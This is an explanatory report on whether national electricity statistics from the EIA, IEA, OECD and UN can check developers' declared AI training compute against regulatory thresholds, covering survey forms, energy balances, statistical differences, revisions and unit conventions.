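# Can national electricity statistics be used to check declared AI training compute?

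## What would it mean to check AI training compute with electricity data?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have written rules that apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed number, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would set limits in the same unit. Declared compute is the figure that the developer calculates and reports. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a rival government, that checks this figure without having to trust the developer, so it needs evidence from another source. Electricity data is an obvious candidate because all computers use electricity and governments have long measured it.

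### Operations and watt-hours

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Both consist of additions and multiplications across large tables of numbers, according to JOLT Digest, the online companion of a Harvard law journal. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that newer training methods such as self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, rely heavily on inference-style computation.

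FLOP is a total. The speed of a chip is a rate, which engineers state in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two connect as follows:

training compute = number of chips × maximum FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of their maximum rate that the chips achieve in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster (a group of linked chips) with a combined maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s passes 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. This is the hardware-based way to count training compute. A developer can also calculate it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both figures.

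Electricity, like compute, can be measured as a rate or as a total. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and energy, in watt-hours, is the total used over time. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) for 30 days uses 72,000 megawatt-hours, or 72 gigawatt-hours (GWh). National statistics mostly report energy, in GWh or in terawatt-hours (1,000 GWh each). Grid connection contracts mostly specify power, in MW, which limits how much a site can use but doesn't show how much it did use. Since training compute is a total, it should be compared with energy, and a verifier who has only a power figure also needs to know how long the site drew that power.

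### The thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which nobody can test before the model exists. Erben and colleagues give the usual reasons: models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the total before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, and large training runs are so expensive that the rules affect only companies with a lot of money. They concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now also improve results by using more compute at inference. Whether a compute threshold catches the right models is a separate question from whether anyone can check the declared total.

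Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

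In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The order's compute threshold was the first in force anywhere, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. His own order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a public release and prohibits licensing requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

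In the United States, the states now set the thresholds. The table is current as of December 2026. Its EU dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the state entries from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the Korean entry from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
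| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP, alongside other criteria | Risk assessment and management | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
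| New York | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the three states the duty to publish a safety framework falls on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may not last. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues had wanted a threshold that picks out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

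Converting electricity into operations depends on which operations a rule counts. The bill behind California's law covered "integer or floating-point operations", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations. A chip draws power for both. Even careful publications can also confuse totals with rates. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold, which is a total, as 10²⁶ operations per second. That rate is a million times the capacity at which the old US order required companies to report a cluster.

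### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declares 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold, the declaration is incorrect. A developer that declares one model truthfully but omits another has made an incomplete declaration, even though everything in it is true.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides completeness into two parts. The verifier has to account for everything that known data centres did, and also make sure that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work. Electricity data is more useful for the first task. At a known site, the energy total limits how much computation can have taken place, and any energy use beyond what the declared work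 needs has to be explained. A hidden site has no declaration to compare with, and the verifier must find it first.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act already requires providers to document a model's training compute, its training time and its "known or estimated energy consumption". Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the energy figure to infer how many hours the hardware ran, convert those hours into FLOP, and compare the result with the declared total. They consider this highly feasible, but note that the provider supplies all the numbers, so a provider who falsifies them consistently will pass. To detect this, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

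The tolerances are also wide. Two honest estimates of the same run, one from hardware and one from parameters, can differ by a factor of 2, and Erben and colleagues describe a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. The developer who declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵ understated the figure by a factor of less than six, which is enough to escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk but falls short of that tenfold gap.

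### Why electricity

Electricity data is attractive partly because chips need power for as long as they work, and frontier training uses thousands of them for months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that compute suits verification because advanced AI requires it, outsiders can detect the space and resources it takes up, its quantity can be measured, and few companies have much of it. Most of these reasons also apply to the power supply.

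Utilities already meter the electricity they sell, so the meters, the records and the people who read them are in place before any AI rule exists. By comparison, the Board expects sophisticated verification features on chips to take a few years to develop and install widely. The exception is power that a data centre generates on its own site, which never passes through the utility's sales meter.

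Energy figures have been used to test official claims before. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite economists who compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and took the discrepancies as a sign of exaggeration. The analogy to training compute is loose, because GDP and national energy use both cover a whole economy, whereas a training run takes place in one building or a few. Wasil and colleagues have in mind the energy that reaches a particular data centre, and they expect even this to convert into FLOP only coarsely, perhaps well enough to catch large violations.

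Electricity data are one of many ways to check declared training compute. Chips could record and report their own activity, which would give the most detail but depends on security features that engineers have not finished. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips for a verifier to compare with the declared work. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if states allowed access, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Satellites can detect buildings, cooling equipment and heat, though Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Employees could provide information through a whistleblower programme or in interviews. Compared with these methods, electricity data are easy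 to gather but reveal little. A power reading does not show what the chips computed, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it.

Authors also mean different things by energy monitoring. Wasil and colleagues include grid data that spies obtain, so they list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues group power meters with the devices a verifier would attach to the hardware inside a data centre. An argument that holds for one may fail for the other, and neither is a published national statistic.

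### Three levels of electricity data

**National statistics** are totals for a whole country or for broad groups of users, such as industry or households. A statistical office, a ministry or a specialised body such as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects them, largely through questionnaires to power producers and suppliers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), the OECD and the United Nations gather figures from governments. Most series are monthly or annual and appear weeks to more than a year after the period they cover. Anyone relying on them has to trust both the companies that reported the figures and the government that compiled them. This is a small concern for a regulator checking a domestic company, but a larger one under an international agreement, because the government that compiled the figures may be the one under suspicion.

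**Records about single facilities** come from several sources. The utility has billing meter data, which may be recorded hourly or more often even if the bill is monthly. The grid operator has a connection agreement, typically signed once and then amended. Local authorities hold building and generator permits, and the facility's operator may publish a yearly environmental report. The verifier has to trust whoever made each record, including the facility's operator if it uses the environmental report. The verifier also needs a legal right to see the data, because a customer's consumption is usually confidential. A state that owns its utilities controls much of this evidence.

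**A meter that the verifier controls** is a device that the verifier has installed or examined, either on a declared data centre's power supply or on the equipment inside. It can record continuously, at whatever interval the parties agree. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that detect tampering and whose readings and integrity can be verified remotely. With such a meter, the verifier doesn't have to rely on the operator's account of the site's electricity use, but it must trust the device, the seals around it and its own knowledge of the wiring, because the readings would miss any power drawn through a cable that bypasses the meter. The operator or its government must also agree to the meter's use. Much of the equipment is not yet available. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable sensors, or identifying existing ones, among the field's open problems.

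## How do the EIA, IEA, OECD and UN produce national electricity figures?

National electricity statistics start with the meters that utilities read to bill their customers. If a data centre in Virginia used one kilowatt-hour in March 2025, the utility billed the data centre and then included that kilowatt-hour in the sales figures it sends to the EIA. The EIA passes national totals to the IEA, and the UN compiles its own tables. The kilowatt-hour is still counted in these totals, but the data centre is not named in them or in the utility's report, because utilities report their sales by type of customer.

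### What utilities report

The EIA runs ten electric power surveys, described in an August 2025 Federal Register notice. It sends them to grid operators and to the companies that generate, deliver and sell electricity. It has only recently begun to survey data centres themselves.

The EIA's central survey of electricity consumption is Form EIA-861, which utilities and other sellers of electricity must file by 30 April for the previous calendar year. According to the EIA instructions, a company that fails to file risks a civil penalty of up to $13,273 a day, and a knowingly false answer is a federal crime. The company enters the megawatt-hours it sold, the revenue and the number of customers for each state and for each of four sectors: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. The instructions place data centres in the commercial sector, along with street lighting and municipalities.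 This sector accounted for 1,503 TWh of the 4,080 TWh that US companies sold in 2025, according to the EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024*.

In some states, a customer can buy electricity from one company and have another deliver it. Both companies report the same kilowatt-hours, one as energy sold and the other as energy delivered, and the EIA leaves the deliveries out of total sales to avoid counting the same electricity twice. The EIA's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists about 594 of the 3,975 TWh sold in 2024 as coming from these energy-only sellers.

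The EIA counts about 3,427 entities, and the largest 1,735 or so fill in the full form. The rest account for only about 2 per cent of the total. They file a short version and complete the full one every eight years, so that the EIA can estimate what they leave out in between. For monthly figures, the EIA relies on a sample of about 650 companies, which report on Form EIA-861M.

### What power plants report

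Two other forms cover generation. Plant operators file Form EIA-860, a yearly inventory of power plants and their generators, in January and February. They report how much electricity the plants generated and what fuel they burned on Form EIA-923. About 3,600 plants report monthly, by the end of the following month. The others, which the EIA estimates at about 11,100, report once a year and have roughly 45 days to file after the form opens in early January.

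The EIA requires a plant to file both forms if it meets two conditions. Its generators must have a combined nameplate capacity (the manufacturer's specified maximum output) of at least 1 MW. The generators or their facility must also be connected to the local or regional grid and able to draw power from it or deliver power to it.

The 1 MW threshold is low enough to include any generating plant that could run a large AI cluster, but the grid condition excludes some of these plants. However large it is, a data centre that has its own gas turbines does not have to file either form unless it is connected to the grid. If no utility sells it electricity, its consumption is also missing from Form EIA-861.

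Operators also give each plant an industry code for its main purpose, which the EIA uses to assign the plant to a sector. Plants that exist to sell electricity go into the electric power sector, those belonging to factories, mines and farms into the industrial sector, and most others, including a data centre's own plant, into the commercial sector. Commercial plants generated 15.3 TWh in 2025, less than 0.1 TWh more than in 2024. On-site generation at data centres may have grown by more than this, because the EIA counts turbines next to a data centre in the electric power sector if a power company owns them and sells the output to the data centre, and turbines without a grid connection may not appear at all.

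### From national offices to the IEA, OECD and UN

The IEA is an autonomous agency that governments set up within the OECD in 1974. The OECD has no separate electricity survey of comparable scope, and the electricity figures in its publications generally come from the IEA. An "IEA total" and an "OECD total" in the same table still differ because they cover different groups of countries. All 32 IEA members belong to the OECD, but six of the OECD's 38 members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Israel and Slovenia) were outside the IEA when it published *World Energy Balances* (2025).

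Every year, national administrations in the OECD and the EU fill in a set of questionnaires shared by the IEA, Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) and the UN Economic Commission for Europe. One covers electricity and heat, and the others cover coal, oil, natural gas and renewables. Because the questionnaires are shared, a country such as France doesn't have to prepare different answers for the IEA and Eurostat. The UN Statistics Division has its own annual questionnaire, which matters most for countries that don't fill in the shared ones.

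The US figures sent to the IEA come from the EIA's surveys. By this stage, a kilowatt-hour used in Virginia is part of a single national figure for commercial and public services. IEA staff check the figures they receive, ask about any that look wrong, and publish a table for each country. The April 2025 edition of the balances covered 71 countries, including China, which is not a member but one of 13 "association countries". The IEA does not measure electricity use itself, so its publication of a figure adds little independent evidence that the figure is true.

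The United Nations' *International Recommendations for Energy Statistics (IRES)* (2018) provides the common rules. It defines energy products and flows, lists the data that countries should collect, and includes templates for energy balances and guidance on missing data, quality and confidentiality. The UN Statistics Division drafted it with two expert groups, and the contributors included officials from national statistical offices and energy ministries, the IEA and Eurostat.

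IRES is not legally binding. The UN Statistical Commission adopted it as a statistical standard in February 2011 and "encouraged its implementation in all countries". Legal duties to report come from other laws, such as the federal law that requires American companies to answer the EIA and the EU regulation on energy statistics that requires member states to report to Eurostat. Negotiators of an AI agreement could save a lot of work by borrowing IRES definitions, but they would have to write the reporting duty and any right of inspection themselves.

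### What the definitions include

Gross generation is all the electricity a power plant's generators produce. Net generation is what remains after the plant uses some of it for pumps, cooling and lighting. The EIA publishes net generation. An electricity balance that starts from gross generation must list the plants' own use on a separate line. The difference between gross and net is one of several reasons the agencies' totals disagree, and it is easy to compare one country's gross figure with another's net figure by mistake.

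**Main activity producers and autoproducers.** A main activity producer's primary business is generating electricity for sale. An autoproducer generates electricity wholly or partly for its own use, to support some other business. *Energy Statistics*, a set of IEA training slides (Robin, 2019), gives steel mills and paper mills as examples. The classification does not depend on whether the owner is a state or a private company, and under the IEA's definition a main activity producer's sale "need not take place through the public grid". A data centre operator that builds its own turbines is therefore an autoproducer. If a separate power company builds identical turbines on the same plot and sells the operator the electricity, that company is a main activity producer, even though the chips and the energy are the same. A verifier who looks for on-site generation only among autoproducers will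 miss the second case.

Some electricity is lost as heat in power lines and transformers on the way to the customer. The EIA's *How much electricity is lost in electricity transmission and distribution* puts US losses at about 5 per cent of the electricity transmitted and distributed from 2018 to 2022.

**Final consumption by sector** is the electricity that households, businesses and public bodies use. The UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) assigns businesses to sectors by industry code, as far as the data allow. DESNZ's *Methodology notes for the energy balance* warn that the classification may not be consistent, since it depends on what suppliers can provide. A firm's final consumption includes electricity that it generates itself. DESNZ records the fuel burned to generate that electricity separately, under electricity generation by autoproducers, and does not show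 which industry used the fuel.

### An energy balance with numbers

Statisticians combine these pieces in an energy balance, which compares a country's energy supply with its uses. A full balance has columns for electricity and for coal, oil, gas and other fuels, all converted into one unit. Electricity is easy to convert because meters already measure it as energy, whereas the energy in a tonne of coal depends on the mine. The table below covers only electricity, for an invented medium-sized country.

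| Line | TWh | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gross generation, main activity producers | 92 | Power companies |
| Gross generation, autoproducers | 8 | Factories and other sites with their own plants |
| Imports | 6 | Grid operator |
| Exports | −2 | Grid operator |
| **Total supply** | **104** | |
| Power plants' own use | 4 | Power plants |
| Transmission and distribution losses | 6 | Network companies |
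| Industry | 34 | Suppliers' bills and factories' returns |
| Households | 30 | Suppliers' bills |
| Commercial and public services | 27 | Suppliers' bills |
| Transport | 2 | Suppliers' bills |
| **Total recorded use** | **103** | |
| **Statistical difference** | **1** | Statistical office's calculation |

Supply and use must be physically equal, but the recorded figures differ by 1 TWh, or about 1 per cent of supply, because different companies measured different things at different times. Honest mistakes could explain the whole difference. Suppliers' bills may have run two weeks behind the calendar, so that 0.4 TWh used during a cold spell at the end of December was counted in the following year's sales. Factories may also have reported 0.6 TWh as generation but forgotten to report it as consumption.

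The sign of the difference depends on convention. DESNZ subtracts demand from supply, which gives +1 TWh here. The IEA's *World Energy Statistics 2024 Edition* subtracts supply from demand, which gives −1 TWh.

Now suppose the country has a 100 MW data centre that runs all year and uses 0.9 TWh. If the supplier bills it like any other commercial customer, the electricity appears in both halves of the table and doesn't affect the statistical difference, whether or not the operator has declared its AI training. If the data centre generates its own power off the grid and nobody reports it, the electricity is missing from both halves, and the difference is again unaffected. The difference grows only if the power plants report the generation and the supplier leaves out the sale. A developer that wants to hide a training run doesn't need the sale to be left out, since it can let the utility report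 it correctly. The statistical difference measures how consistent the statistics are with each other, so it is a poor way to detect undeclared computing.

A very small difference may also indicate a problem. DESNZ considers a moderate difference normal and prefers it to zero, because a balance with no difference suggests that data suppliers adjusted their figures to fit.

### How large the gap is in practice

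For the United States, the published tables do not show a separate statistical difference. The EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025) gave these figures for 2024 in its June edition:

- net generation of 4,304 TWh, plus imports of 33 TWh, minus exports of 19 TWh, for a supply of 4,318 TWh
- sales of 3,962 TWh and direct use of 136 TWh (electricity that industrial and commercial sites generate and use themselves), for a recorded use of 4,098 TWh

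That leaves 220 TWh, or 5.1 per cent of supply, which the EIA labels "T&D Losses and Unaccounted for" (T&D is transmission and distribution). According to an EIA note to an older table, the line combines losses that utilities reported, volumes they could not account for, and discrepancies that appeared when the EIA balanced the table.

Utilities calculate their own losses in the same way. On Form EIA-861, a company adds up all the electricity it generated or bought, subtracts what it sold, gave away or used, and enters the rest as losses. If it overlooks a sale of 1 TWh, its reported losses rise by 1 TWh and the form still balances. Losses are also large compared with any single customer's use. A change of 0.2 percentage points in the national loss rate amounts to about 9 TWh, as much as ten 100 MW data centres use in a year.

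In the UK, DESNZ records physical losses from transmission and distribution separately from metering and accounting discrepancies, which go into the statistical difference. It expects the difference to stay below 0.5 per cent for each fuel. The UK's electricity supply is a little over 300 TWh a year, so a gap of about 1.5 TWh would be within the expected range. The IEA's manual, which DESNZ quotes, has a looser guideline of below 1 per cent for major supplies such as electricity. In China, which uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, that would allow a gap of up to about 100 TWh. These tolerances indicate how large a discrepancy can be before a statistical office feels obliged to look for its cause, though the actual difference in a given year may be much smaller.

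When statisticians do look into a difference, the IEA instructs them in its manual to find out which data are wrong or incomplete. If they can't, they should leave the difference in the table so that readers can see the size of the problem. DESNZ generally trusts the supply data more, since supply is easier to measure and the data come from fewer sources. It also compares industrial energy use with the growth of industrial output in the national accounts. Such checks can detect a misplaced decimal point or a missing return from a large company, but they are much less likely to detect a false figure that is plausible.

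### Estimated values

Some values in national and international tables are imputed, meaning that statisticians calculated or estimated them instead of observing them. The IEA now attaches a code to each value in its database. "A" marks a normal, observed value, "I" an imputed one, "P" a provisional one and "C" a confidential one. "D" means that the definition differs from that used in the rest of the dataset. "O" marks a gap where a value is missing, and "M" a gap where no value can exist. "N" means that the IEA has no information on the value's status.

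The IEA applies the "I" code to any calculation by its own staff, including estimates, simple sums of countries' figures and conversions that use a fuel's heat content. A regional total marked "I" may therefore consist entirely of good measurements. Conversely, a government may have estimated a figure marked "A" before sending it to the IEA. For countries outside the OECD that do not submit annual questionnaires, the IEA offers more detailed codes, but only for 2019 onwards.

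US figures include several kinds of estimates. The EIA tells companies to report estimates on Form EIA-861 where they lack exact data. It also estimates the output of solar installations below the 1 MW reporting threshold. Its estimate for 2025 was 93 TWh, on top of the 4,425 TWh from larger plants.

The estimate of direct use matters more for AI. The EIA calculated the 136 TWh for 2024 by working out what share of their generation industrial and commercial sites used themselves in 2023, then applying that share to their 2024 generation. This works as long as the share changes slowly. If data centres began to generate much more of their own power within a year, the first estimate could miss part of the change, and the EIA would correct it only after receiving the annual returns.

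Imputation can also hide gaps in the data. For its 2024 edition, the IEA had complete 2023 supply figures from some countries but not a full breakdown of their consumption, so it adjusted "final consumption not elsewhere specified" to make the flows consistent. This is a sensible way to publish early, but it means that a small statistical difference in a provisional year is weak evidence that the data are good.

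### Delay and revision

The kilowatt-hour metered in March 2025 takes about two years to reach the IEA's annual table. Sales for that month entered the EIA's monthly estimates within a few months. The utility's annual return was due on 30 April 2026, and the EIA (2026) released early data from the 2025 power plant survey on 1 July. The EIA scheduled its electricity profiles for 2025 for November 2026. The IEA published its first balances for 2023 in April 2025, so on the same timetable those for 2025 will appear in April 2027, long after the two-week notification deadline in the EU's AI Act has passed.

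The EIA also revises figures after publishing them. The first release of most annual data is preliminary because it often relies on monthly estimates, and the EIA replaces it when the final survey results arrive. According to its *Monthly Energy Review*, the EIA may also revise older years when a source changes or a better method becomes available. A plant operator that finds an error on Form EIA-923 must correct the month in which it occurred rather than adjust the current month to compensate, so a figure for last spring can change in the autumn.

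The table compares earlier US figures with the final ones. The earlier 2024 figures date from June 2025. The earlier 2025 figure comes from a March 2026 EIA release, which Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026) reported.

| Item | Earlier figure (TWh) | Final figure (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net generation, 2024 | 4,304 | 4,309 | +0.1% |
| Sales to customers, 2024 | 3,962 | 3,975 | +0.3% |
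| Direct use, 2024 | 136 | 135 | −0.7% |
| Net generation, 2025 | 4,430 | 4,425 | −0.1% |

These revisions are small by the standards of economic statistics but still considerable in absolute terms, though two years are too few to establish a typical revision. The upward revision of 2024 sales was 13 TWh, enough to run fifteen 100 MW data centres for a year. If imports and exports stayed the same, it also reduced the EIA's remainder for losses and unaccounted-for electricity from 220 to about 212 TWh.

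Monthly figures are less reliable than annual ones, which matters when matching electricity use to a training run of a few weeks. The EIA reports generation by calendar month but sales by billing period, which varies by type of customer and may include days from the month before or after. It therefore warns that sales and generation may not match exactly in a given month. DESNZ similarly allows for a statistical difference above the usual 0.5 per cent in its preliminary quarterly data.

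## Why do the agencies' figures disagree, and does the disagreement matter here?

Energy agencies disagree most about fuels and primary energy. Primary energy is the energy in a natural resource before anyone converts it, such as the energy in coal before a power plant burns it. Two agencies' totals for the world's primary energy can differ by 10 per cent or more. Their electricity figures differ by less, and for other reasons, only some of which would affect a check on training compute.

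### Units

The IEA publishes its energy balances in joules and tonnes of oil equivalent (toe), while the EIA uses British thermal units (Btu). Chinese statistics often use tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). By the IEA's definition a toe is 41.868 gigajoules, roughly the heat in a tonne of crude oil. A tce is 29.3 gigajoules. One TWh of electricity therefore equals:

- 3.6 petajoules (PJ)
- 3.412 trillion Btu
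- 86,000 toe
- about 123,000 tce

All four are the same quantity, so converting between them adds no disagreement beyond rounding. For fuels, an agency also has to decide how much energy a barrel, tonne or cubic metre contains. The IEA mostly uses values that national governments supply. If a government supplies none for natural gas, the IEA uses a standard average.

### Gross and net calorific values

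A fuel's calorific value is the heat that a given amount of it releases when burned. Burning also produces water vapour, which carries away some of the heat. The gross calorific value includes this heat, while the net value excludes it. The EIA's *British Thermal Unit Conversion Factors* (2024) gives gross values, whereas the IEA uses net ones. According to the IEA, the net value is about 5 per cent lower for coal and oil and 9 to 10 per cent lower for natural gas. The two are identical for electricity because it is not burned.

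Newell, Iler and Raimi (2018), in *Global Energy Outlooks Comparison Methods*, measured how much such choices matter. They divided each agency's oil figure in energy units by its figure in barrels to find the energy content that the agency had assumed. The EIA's value was about 9 per cent higher than the IEA's for oil and over 12 per cent higher for natural gas. Experts at the EIA told them that the main reason was the use of gross instead of net values.

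A later version of the study, *Global Energy Outlook Comparison Methods* (Raimi and Newell, 2024), supports this explanation. After Raimi and Newell converted the EIA's figures from gross to net with standard factors, the remaining difference in energy content was less than 0.1 per cent for oil and other liquids, about 1 per cent for gas and 3.5 per cent for coal.

### Primary energy from nuclear and wind power

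A coal plant burns fuel that someone has weighed. A wind farm has no fuel, so statisticians need a rule for turning its electricity into primary energy. The EIA's *Alternative Measures for the Energy Content of Noncombustible Renewables* (2024) describes three:

- **Captured energy** counts only the electricity that the wind farm produces, at 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour.
- **Fossil fuel equivalency** counts the fuel that an average fossil-fuelled plant would have burned to produce the same electricity.
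- **Incident energy** counts everything that reaches the device, such as all the sunlight that strikes a solar panel. Few plants record this, and the EIA has not published totals on this basis.

The EIA switched from fossil fuel equivalency to captured energy in September 2023 and recalculated earlier years. It wanted to follow IRES, the UN's common rules for energy statistics. It also argued that the old method made less sense once renewables began to displace other renewables instead of fossil fuels. The IEA had already abandoned a similar method, partly because it meant little in countries that rely heavily on hydropower. The Energy Institute, which took over the *Statistical Review of World Energy* from bp, changed its method in the 2025 edition.

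Comparisons made before these changes are out of date, and so are some later ones. The EIA notice *Changes to the Monthly Energy Review (MER)* postponed the changes for the agency's International Energy Outlook. Raimi and Newell used the 2023 edition of that outlook, so their table still shows the EIA treating wind power as 41.6 per cent efficient. Anyone who takes this for the EIA's current rule will overstate wind's primary energy by a factor of 2.4.

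For nuclear power, the IEA counts the reactor's heat as primary energy. If a country does not supply that figure, the IEA's *Electricity information* (2026) assumes that the plant turned 33 per cent of the heat into electricity, so 1 TWh of nuclear electricity counts as 3.6 ÷ 0.33, or 10.9 PJ. Raimi and Newell give the EIA's assumption as 32 per cent, which results in 11.3 PJ. Both agencies now treat wind power as 100 per cent efficient, so 1 TWh of it counts as 3.6 PJ.

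| Rule | 1 TWh of nuclear (PJ) | 1 TWh of wind (PJ) | 1 TWh of geothermal (PJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 10.9 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Energy Institute, since 2025 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 36 |
| EIA, since September 2023 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| EIA's 2023 outlook, old rule | 11.3 | 8.7 | 10.8 |

The OECD generally uses the IEA's figures. The Energy Institute describes its method as consistent with IRES, so UN figures should match its row. The one large disagreement left is over geothermal power. The EIA counts only the electricity, while the IEA and the Energy Institute count the underground heat and assume that plants convert 10 per cent of it into electricity, so their figures are ten times as high. Yet the EIA and the Energy Institute both cite IRES in support of their methods.

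The division is easy to get wrong. Raimi and Newell illustrate the old method with a wind turbine that generates 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) and a fossil-fuelled plant that is 38 per cent efficient. They give the turbine's primary energy as 3.8 MWh, but 1 MWh divided by 0.38 is 2.6 MWh.

### Firewood and other fuels that nobody sells

Many households in poorer countries cook with wood, dung or crop waste that they gather themselves, which statisticians call traditional biomass. The IEA, the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and ExxonMobil included it in the outlooks that Newell and colleagues compared, but the EIA and BP counted only fuels that people buy and sell. The omitted fuels came to about 51 quadrillion Btu in 2015, or 9 per cent of the world's primary energy, so the EIA's and BP's world totals were 8 to 13 per cent lower than the others. In the 2024 study the gap was up to 8 per cent.

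The figures that do include traditional biomass are also uncertain. The IEA rates its data on biofuels and waste in Africa as low quality and uses population growth to help fill the gaps. None of this matters much for data centres, which do not use traditional biomass.

### How closely the totals can agree

Newell and Iler worked on this problem for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Newell had earlier been head of the EIA. The 2018 study, which they wrote with Raimi, updated a method from 2015 for making the outlooks of agencies and oil companies comparable. It has five steps:

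1. Convert every total into quadrillion Btu.
2. Adjust BP's and the EIA's fossil fuel figures to the energy contents that the IEA assumes.
3. Convert the EIA's renewable electricity from TWh into Btu.
4. Apply the IEA's efficiencies to nuclear and renewable power.
5. Put biofuels in the same category everywhere, together with oil.

These adjustments changed the EIA's total for 2015 by 56 quadrillion Btu and BP's by 32. For comparison, all of Central and South America used about 30. Excluding fuels that are not sold, the adjusted totals of the EIA, BP and OPEC were within 1.2 per cent of the IEA's. ExxonMobil's was 3.9 per cent higher, partly because it included gas that oil producers burn off at the well.

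The close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because Newell and colleagues used the IEA's conventions as their benchmark and so measured agreement with the IEA. Some of the others also start from the IEA's data, including ExxonMobil in 2018 and, at least in part, Enerdata, Equinor and Shell by 2024. If the IEA has a wrong figure for a country, several of these organisations may repeat it. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) still has a section on harmonisation, so differences between the organisations' figures remain a problem.

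### Does the disagreement disappear in kilowatt-hours?

If most of the disagreement comes from fuels and primary energy, it should disappear when agencies compare electricity in kilowatt-hours. Newell and colleagues largely agree, concluding that figures in physical units such as TWh are "less subject to these concerns", though the underlying data can still differ.

Raimi and Newell compare the same power plants in both ways for 2021, which allows a direct test. The table shows how far bp's and the EIA's world figures were from the IEA's.

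| World, 2021 | bp, primary energy | bp, TWh | EIA, primary energy | EIA, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | +7% | −0.3% | −6.5% | +0.1% |
| Hydropower | +11% | −0.2% | +5.7% | +5.6% |

The gaps for bp almost disappear when measured in TWh. They came mainly from the adjustment, because Raimi and Newell applied one average efficiency to all years up to 2050. Raimi and Newell estimate that the correct value for 2021 would have reduced both gaps to about 3 per cent even in primary energy. The EIA's nuclear gap also disappears in TWh.

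The gap between the EIA's and the IEA's hydropower figures probably comes from an adjustment for the difference between gross and net generation. The EIA's figures are net, meaning they exclude the electricity that plants use themselves, whereas the IEA's annual figures are gross. Raimi and Newell therefore multiplied all the EIA's generation figures by 1.05. That is reasonable for nuclear plants, which need a lot of power for their pumps, but hydropower plants use much less of their own output. Without the extra 5 per cent, the EIA's hydropower figure falls from 4,540 to 4,324 TWh, only 0.6 per cent above the IEA's 4,299 TWh.

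The claim is therefore mostly right. Measuring electricity in kilowatt-hours removes the disagreements about heat, firewood and primary energy, but agencies still differ on which electricity they count.

### American electricity under three definitions

The three agencies' newest US figures cover different years. The EIA's run to 2025, the IEA's April 2026 edition ends in 2024 for OECD countries, and the United Nations' *2023 Energy Statistics Yearbook* (2025) ends in 2023. According to the EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026), generation grew by 2.8 per cent in 2025, so the latest EIA and IEA figures would differ by about that much even if both agencies defined generation the same way.

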